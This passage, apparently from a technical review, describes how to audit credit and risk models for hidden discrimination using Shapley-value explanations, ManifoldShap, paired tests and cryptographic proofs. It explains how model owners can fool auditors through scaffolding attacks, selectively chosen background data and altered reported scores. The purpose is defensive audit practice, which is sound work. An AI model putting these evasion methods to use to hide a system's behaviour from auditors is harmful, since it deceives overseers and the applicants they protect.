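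Conditional values can also reveal discrimination by proxy. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the other features. An auditor could find a model's hidden dependence on race the same way after a bank removes race from the inputs.

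One reply is that a conditional value for race doesn't show where the dependence comes from, so the auditor can't tell the bank which input to change. Another is that simpler tools exist. Chen and colleagues mention correlation analysis, and an auditor who has the decisions on real applicants can compare approval rates between racial groups. That comparison uses only real inputs, but it describes groups, and a refused applicant may want to know about her own case.

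### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues argue that the right value depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal values for understanding a particular model ("true to the model") and conditional values when the model is only a means of studying the world ("true to the data").

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses a refused loan as its example of explaining a model's behavior. The researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was expected, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is exactly the change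 from setting it to its average. Some steps in the conditional ranking were wasted on features that barely affected the model, so an applicant who wants to know what to change should not rely on conditional values.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. Conditional values spread credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did. But marginal values did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads credit among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

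An audit does not fit either purpose well. The auditor wants to understand the bank's model, so Chen and colleagues would recommend marginal values. But their argument depends on the model treating unrealistic queries the same way it treats real applicants, which it does not do under a scaffolding attack. Attributions that are "true to the model" then describe behaviour that the owner added to mislead the auditor.

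The disagreement has continued into 2026. Olsen and Christensen describe conditional values as standard and leave marginal ones aside, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assigns marginal values to debugging and conditional ones to measuring predictive importance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs the same fairness test on US income data with both. It also lists Aas and colleagues among the supporters of marginal values, although they built their estimator to compute conditional ones. Checking which formula a paper uses is therefore safer than relying on the label.

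### Marginal filling within a realistic region

ManifoldShap, the method that Taufiq and colleagues propose, tries to keep the causal meaning of marginal values without querying the model on unrealistic inputs. The auditor first marks out a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs. She then fills hidden features as for marginal values but uses only the hybrids that fall inside the region:

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\}\bigr]}{\mathbb P\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr)}$$

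The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for all others. The auditor can discard hybrids outside the region before querying the model. To define the region, she can train a classifier to separate real rows from perturbed ones, or estimate the density of the data and keep everything above a threshold. She can set the threshold so that the region covers a chosen share of real cases, such as 99.9 percent.

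Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ inside the region, their values of $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$. They also prove that no other averaging distribution with the same guarantee is closer to the marginal distribution in total variation distance. Exact conditional values lack this guarantee if the region leaves out some real people, because the two models may treat those people differently.

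The guarantee that unused features get zero is much weaker. It holds if the region is a box, meaning each feature has a permitted range that doesn't depend on the others. Correlated data rarely form a box. In the example with the exact copy, the region contains only (0,0) and (1,1), and ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25, the same as the conditional value.

When one feature is an imperfect copy of another, the attributions depend on ManifoldShap's probability threshold. If race and neighbourhood match for 90 percent of people, each of the two mismatched combinations has a probability of 0.05. A threshold of 0.01 includes both combinations, and ManifoldShap gives race 0.5 and the unused neighbourhood 0. A threshold of 0.1 excludes them, and each feature gets 0.25. The lower threshold distinguishes the feature the model uses from the one that is only correlated with it, but it also lets the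 owner hide the use of race by deciding mismatched applicants by neighbourhood. The owner would then have to stop discriminating by race against those applicants, who are one tenth of the population.

In practice, the applicant being explained must also lie inside the region, so if the region covers 99.9 percent of people, one in a thousand gets no explanation. For every set of known features, some hybrids must fall inside the region too. When columns obey an exact rule, as the population shares in Communities and Crime do, almost no hybrids fall inside unless the auditor draws the region loosely.

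In the simulation with a correlation of 0.85, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4 percent of cases, while marginal values never did. When Taufiq and colleagues changed the model's behaviour outside the realistic region, the share rose to about 10 percent for ManifoldShap and to more than 50 percent for marginal values.

They then repeated the scaffolding attack on COMPAS and Communities and Crime, explaining 500 cases from each. The harmless rule used two synthetic columns that correlated with the sensitive feature. On COMPAS, the columns were 1 for about 90 percent of African American defendants and 0 for everyone else. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most cases and never ranked a synthetic column first. Marginal and conditional values ranked a synthetic column first more often than they ranked race first.

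The design of this test favoured ManifoldShap. As the paper describes it, the same classifier defined the auditor's region and triggered the harmless rule, so ManifoldShap never queried the model where that rule applied. A real auditor would not have the owner's classifier. The test is also weaker evidence against conditional values than it looks. Every defendant with a 1 in a synthetic column is African American, so if the biased rule decides all real cases, exact conditional values give that column and race the same credit for these defendants. Only estimation error would then determine which of the two ranked first.

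*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes Joint Baseline Shapley, which multiplies the model's output on each query by the density of the data at that point, so unrealistic queries contribute almost nothing. A feature is sure to get zero attribution only if neither the model nor the density varies with it. Taufiq and colleagues object that the method explains the product of the model and the density instead of the model. In their counterexample, two independent features follow a standard normal distribution and the model outputs $\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ completely, so the only feature the model uses gets zero, which is a more dangerous error in an audit than crediting a feature the model ignores.

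Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background rows near the explained case, is also a compromise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues expect it to keep the properties of marginal values while staying close to the data, if the bandwidth is small and the data form a reasonably coherent shape. The data in the exact-copy example do not meet the second condition. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the attributions at (1,1) are about 0.009 for $x_1$ and −0.009 for $x_2$. Both are close to zero, although the model uses one of the features, and after the rescaling that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend, the two features look about equally important.

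### Which value for which audit question

| Audit question | Suitable value | How an owner could still distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model read race? | marginal | by changing the answers to inputs that no applicant submits |
| Do decisions vary with race, directly or through other features? | conditional, or a comparison of approval rates | for conditional values, by adding correlated columns or exploiting a poor estimate |
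| Does race matter when only realistic combinations count? | ManifoldShap | by changing the answers to rare inputs inside the auditor's region |
| What could a refused applicant change? | marginal | as for the first question |

For the first question, a nonzero marginal value is much more reliable evidence than a value of zero. Sampling error aside, a nonzero value proves that changing race alone changes some output, though perhaps only for unrealistic inputs. IME makes this easy to check because its paired queries differ only in the measured feature. A value of zero proves little if the owner had a reason to hide the model's use of race.

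If the columns and the population stay the same, the bank can change an exact conditional value only by treating real people differently. But a nonzero conditional value for race does not prove that the model reads race. If race has a marginal value of zero and a clearly nonzero conditional value, the bank may be using a proxy openly or hiding its use of race, and the two values are not enough to tell which.

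## Carrying out an audit and checking its result

An auditor should make her main choices before she sees any attributions. Otherwise she could keep changing the settings until the result matched what she expected. The procedure below combines the defences already described with ordinary statistical practice:

1. Fix the question and the kind of attribution that answers it.
2. Obtain real cases independently of the audited firm.
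3. Choose a perturbation source.
4. Train a classifier to tell held-out real rows from perturbed ones, and report its accuracy.
5. Run the explainer on a model known to use the sensitive feature and on one known not to.
6. Explain a random sample of the firm's decisions.
7. Repeat the explanations with a second perturbation source.
8. Find out why the results disagree, if they do.

### Fixing the question

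Marginal values are suited to checking whether a model uses gender, while conditional values or approval rates are suited to checking whether its decisions vary with gender. An auditor who has found a gap between two groups often also needs to know how much of it comes from gender itself and how much from features the law may allow the model to use.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, describe an attribution for this purpose. The auditor explains cases from one group, takes the background data from the other group, and averages each feature's attribution. The averages $\Phi_i$ add up to the gap between the groups' average outputs:

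$$\sum_i \Phi_i=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal F}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal B}[f(z)]$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the distribution of the explained group and $\mathcal B$ that of the background group. The paper's example is a job that involves carrying heavy objects. The hiring decisions depend only on height and muscle mass, but sex influences both, so any accurate model of the decisions predicts different hiring rates for men and women. Suppose the predicted rates are 30 percent for women and 50 percent for men, and that sex contributes −0.02 to the gap of −0.20, height −0.06 and muscle mass −0.12. Most of the gap then comes from the two physical features, and whether they justify it is a legal question.

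### Obtaining the data

Realistic perturbations do not prevent manipulation if the audited firm selects the background data. Laberge and colleagues showed that a firm can choose real rows that make the sensitive feature look unimportant, without changing its model.

In this scenario, the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone in both groups, and the firm gives her a sample of complete rows. She uses statistical tests to check whether the outputs for those rows look like a random sample of all outputs. The tests raised false alarms for 3.8 to 5.0 percent of honest samples, within the 5 percent limit, but they consistently missed samples selected to reduce the sensitive feature's attribution. On COMPAS and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, the selection reduced that attribution by a median of about 90 percent.

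The tests examine only the model's outputs, so rows that are unusual in every other respect can still pass. The tests also have little power with small samples. The auditor runs four of them, so each has to meet a significance level of 1.25 percent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the shares of outputs below every possible cut-off. With 200 outputs in each sample, as in these experiments, it detects a difference only if the two shares differ by at least about 16 percentage points at some cut-off. With 2,000 outputs in each, a difference of about 5 points is enough.

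Sampling is safer when the auditor does it. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that she collects her own reference cases, which are unlikely to overlap with the firm's training data. If only the firm has suitable data, it can first give her a complete list of row numbers to pick from at random. The firm could still leave people off the list, so she should compare the list's totals for each group with independent records.

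A public authority may be able to demand the data. Article 74 of the EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, as far as their tasks require it. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An authority that audits a bank before December 2027 should therefore not count on this power. Once it has the power, it should request complete tables, because a sample chosen by the bank would bring back the selection problem.

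Article 74 does not give private auditors or applicants the same access. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) describe in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. This is much less than an auditor needs.

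### Testing how realistic the perturbations are

The published comparisons can help an auditor choose a perturbation source, but how realistic the perturbed rows are depends on her own dataset. She can measure this by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from perturbed ones.

The auditor divides her real rows into three parts. She uses the first to train the data generator, the second to train the classifier and the third to test the classifier. She perturbs rows from the second and third parts and collects the inputs exactly as the audited model would receive them, which for SHAP and IME are the hybrid inputs.

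A few precautions keep the test fair:

- All perturbations of one applicant belong in the same part. Otherwise the classifier can memorise her exact age and income and recognise her other copies.
- Generated values need the same rounding as real ones. If real incomes are whole numbers, an income of 2,413.77 reveals a generated row immediately.
- The auditor should also run the test on two random halves of the real data, labelling one half as perturbed. An accuracy well above 0.5 there would reveal a mistake in the test.

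Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 210 of 300 real test rows and 210 of 300 perturbed ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.74. By the total variation argument, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.40, or at least 0.32 allowing for sampling error.

She should try several kinds of classifier and report the most accurate one, measured on rows not used to choose it. She should also report accuracy for different groups of applicants. An overall accuracy of 0.60 could combine 0.57 for nine tenths of the applicants with 0.90 for the rest, and a manipulated model could then hide its bias mainly from that tenth. Low accuracy is encouraging but not conclusive, because the firm may have a better classifier.

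### Testing the explainer on known models

Before explaining the firm's decisions, the auditor trains at least two models of her own on the same kind of data. One uses gender as one of several features, and the other never receives it. She explains both with the settings she chose for the audit.

The first model shows whether the explainer can find the bias. If gender rarely ranks first in that model's explanations, its absence from the top of the firm's explanations is weak evidence that the firm's model doesn't use gender. She can also vary how strongly the first model relies on gender to find the smallest effect her audit would detect. This test would help explain the low top-1 rates on Communities and Crime.

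The second model provides an estimate of the false alarm rate. If gender ranks first in 10 of 200 explanations, the estimated rate is 5 percent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9 percent. The rate applies only to the explainer and settings that produced it. For instance, conditional values can be nonzero for gender because it correlates with other columns, even though the second model has no access to gender.

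The auditor could estimate how often the sensitive feature still ranks first under attack by testing a third model, manipulated and trained to recognise the auditor's own perturbations. A more capable model owner could hide the feature more often, so the auditor should treat this estimate as optimistic.

### How many cases to explain

Suppose the auditor explains $n$ independent cases and each has a probability $p$ of showing the sensitive feature in first place. The chance of at least one such case is

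$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a manipulated model is exposed in one case in five, 20 cases give a 99 percent chance of at least one exposure. But if an honest model puts the sensitive feature first by chance in 5 percent of cases, the same 20 cases give a 64 percent chance of a false alarm. Requiring more exposures reduces the false alarms but also misses more manipulated models:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Manipulated model detected | Honest model wrongly flagged |
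|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 20 cases | 99% | 64% |
| at least 2 of 20 | 93% | 26% |
| at least 3 of 20 | 79% | 8% |
| at least 4 of 20 | 59% | 2% |
| at least 6 of 50 | 95% | 4% |

With these rates, 20 cases are too few for a reliable verdict, but 50 cases with a threshold of six keep both kinds of error at about 5 percent or less.

Whether a few exposed cases are enough to raise the alarm, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja claim, therefore depends on how often an honest model ranks the sensitive feature first. For a single exposed case in 20 to be convincing, with a false-alarm risk below 5 percent, that rate would have to be below about one in 390. At the rates in the table, exactly one exposed case in 20 is about 6.5 times as likely with the honest model as with the manipulated one.

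The honest rate can also be much higher than 5 percent. If all seven COMPAS features were equally likely to rank first, race would rank first in one case in seven. The rule of six in 50 would then wrongly flag an honest model 74 percent of the time. The auditor therefore needs to measure the rate on her own reference model before she sets the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty SHAP explanations that share the same 100 background rows can all err in the same direction, so the auditor should draw a new background for each case. She should choose the cases at random from all the decisions she wants to judge, because a sample of only complaints or refusals could give a different rate.

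### Variation between runs

Two SHAP runs on the same model and person can rank different features first. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per person on a neural network, using 100 background rows each time. The top feature was not the same in all five runs for 8.1 percent of German Credit applicants and 67.7 percent of people in the larger borrower dataset. They did not measure how often a sensitive feature ranks first by chance, so the 5 percent in the sample-size example is an assumption.

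An explanation can be unstable even when the model is confident. For one German Credit applicant, the network predicted a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. Over five runs, the amount of credit ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and her credit history from third to eleventh. No feature was among the top three in more than three runs.

Using more background rows reduces the variation between runs. On the borrower data, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49 to 19 percent. Variation also remained after switching to conditional values. In a test on diabetes data, the top feature changed between runs for 10.1 percent of patients with conditional values and 13.9 percent with marginal ones.

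If an auditor runs each explanation several times and counts a case as exposed whenever any run puts gender first, more of an honest model's cases will count as exposed. For example, if an honest model puts gender first in 5 percent of runs, independently of one another, five runs per case raise its rate to 23 percent of cases. She should instead average the five attributions, rank the features once, and measure the honest model's rate in the same way. Hwang and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the results vary, for example as the range of ranks for each feature.

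The model must stay the same throughout the audit. On the smaller datasets, including German Credit, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. The effect of a model update during the audit could therefore be mistaken for a disagreement between explainers.

### Interpreting disagreement between two sources

The auditor should choose a second source that fails in different ways from the first. Ordinary perturbations and a data generator make a useful pair, because manipulated models often detect ordinary perturbations more easily than generated data. The table lists the main outcomes.

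| Attribution with ordinary perturbations | Attribution with realistic ones | Possible reasons | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | the model uses the feature, or both sources credit it wrongly | the result for the reference model without the feature |
| low | high | manipulation, or credit from correlated columns | whether that reference model shows the same difference |
| high | low | the model uses the feature mainly on unrealistic inputs, or the generator rarely varies it | how often the feature changes in the generated rows |
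| low | low | the model does not use the feature, or the manipulation defeats both sources | how often the audit exposes the manipulated reference model |

Before trying to explain a difference between the perturbation sources, the auditor should check that it is larger than the difference between two runs with the same source. If ordinary perturbations give gender an attribution of 0.02 in one run and 0.05 in another, and the generator gives it 0.06, the difference between the sources does not need an explanation.

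The result that most strongly suggests manipulation is a low attribution with ordinary perturbations and a high one with realistic perturbations. If the honest reference model does not show the same difference, the auditor can look for further evidence with CAD-Detect, which tests whether the audited model's outputs on perturbed inputs are unusual. She can also ask the authority to inspect the model itself.

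### Checking outputs against real decisions

Every perturbation method assumes that the auditor receives the outputs the firm actually uses. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) shows that someone who controls the reporting of a model's scores can change which person gets which score, and so hide a sensitive feature from SHAP and from group comparisons. The study is small and its results are mixed. On a diabetes dataset with 520 patients, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell from 0.47 to almost zero at some settings. On German Credit, the difference started at only 0.06, and five of the six settings made it larger.

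Realistic perturbations do not prevent this manipulation, because the firm alters the outputs after the model has produced them. The auditor can instead compare the reported outputs with the decisions in letters or contracts obtained from applicants. If the firm altered 5 percent of the outputs, a random sample of 60 records would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered output. This check would not catch a firm that also applied the altered scores to its applicants, but that firm would have changed the real outcomes too.

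An auditor can also use the decisions people received to compare outcomes by group. Suppose a bank approved 350 of 500 men and 300 of 500 women. Approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. This comparison uses no perturbed inputs, so a model built to behave differently on such inputs cannot distort the result. It does not show whether the bank used gender or a permitted feature that varies with gender.

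### The case against explanations in adversarial audits

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of individual decisions cannot achieve their legal purpose when the parties have opposing interests. In a cooperative setting, such as a company correcting its own model, everyone benefits from the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan benefits from an explanation the applicant cannot contest.

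An applicant who wants to contest the refusal, or do better next time, needs a true explanation. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no single true explanation. They used four methods to explain one income model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would reverse the decision, gave the largest share to the ninth. A firm can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings and reference data, and through the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, so it can find a convenient explanation without building a model to deceive a particular explainer. Suppose each of four methods ranks race first in 60 percent of cases, independently of the others. In 87 percent of cases, the firm could then find at least one explanation that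 does not rank race first.

They also doubt that testing explanations would help. At best, an examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. In more typical cases the explanation is redundant, because testing the decisions directly would be better. They conclude that if society wants to give firms no discretion at all, it has to forbid black-box models and use interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

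The first argument is most convincing when the firm supplies the explanation. If an auditor fixes the method, settings and data in advance, the firm controls only the model. The auditor also doesn't always need a single true explanation, because a clearly nonzero marginal value for race is evidence regardless of the result from another method.

The argument that IME is redundant is harder to answer, because an auditor who can calculate marginal values can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender and count how often the decision changes. IME's attribution summarises similar evidence by averaging the results of such pairs. This summary is useful if she does not know which feature matters, or has to divide a gap among several features. If she only wants to know whether gender matters, the paired test is simpler and easier to explain to a court. The test still needs realistic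 applications, because a manipulated model can recognise unrealistic pairs too. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a feature that matters only in combination with others.

### Proofs that an explanation follows the agreed procedure

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to respond to Bordt and colleagues. Their system lets a bank keep its model secret while proving to a customer that it calculated a LIME explanation correctly.

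The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It cannot later switch to another model without the customer finding out. For each explanation, it also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the customer that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The proof covers each stage of the calculation:

- The perturbations come from a random number that combines a value fixed by the bank in advance with one sent by the customer. Neither side can choose convenient perturbations.
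- The committed model produced the output for every perturbation.
- The weights and the fitted regression are correct, within a small tolerance.

For the regression, the proof does not repeat the whole calculation. Let $\ell(w)$ be the error that LIME minimises, including its penalty, and $w^*$ the best possible solution. Optimisation theory provides a second function $g$ whose value never exceeds $\ell(w^*)$. Hence

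$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\le \ell(w)-g(u,v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are numbers that the bank supplies. If the right-hand side is below the tolerance, the bank's solution $w$ is close enough to the best one.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three tabular datasets, including German Credit, with 300 perturbations per explanation. For small neural networks, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so a larger model would probably take longer. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of perturbations, LIME's usual 5,000 would take about 20 minutes or more.

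They also tested a variant that first finds the nearest input with a different decision and explains the model there. This avoids an empty explanation when every perturbation near the applicant gets the same decision. A proof for this variant took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the corresponding version of ordinary LIME.

The proof prevents a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, if the customer checks the proven prediction against the decision she received. It also prevents the bank from choosing favourable settings after seeing the case. But the bank could still carry out a scaffolding attack by committing to a model that contains the biased rule, the harmless rule and the recogniser, and every proof would be valid. Because the system adds random noise to the applicant's values, as ordinary LIME does, the recogniser could still detect the perturbations.

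Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a bank from training a model to produce harmless explanations. They suggest adding a proof that covers the training. This could show that the bank trained the model with an agreed procedure and dataset, but someone would still have to judge whether they were acceptable. For future work, they propose explanation methods that resist manipulation and take little computation to prove.
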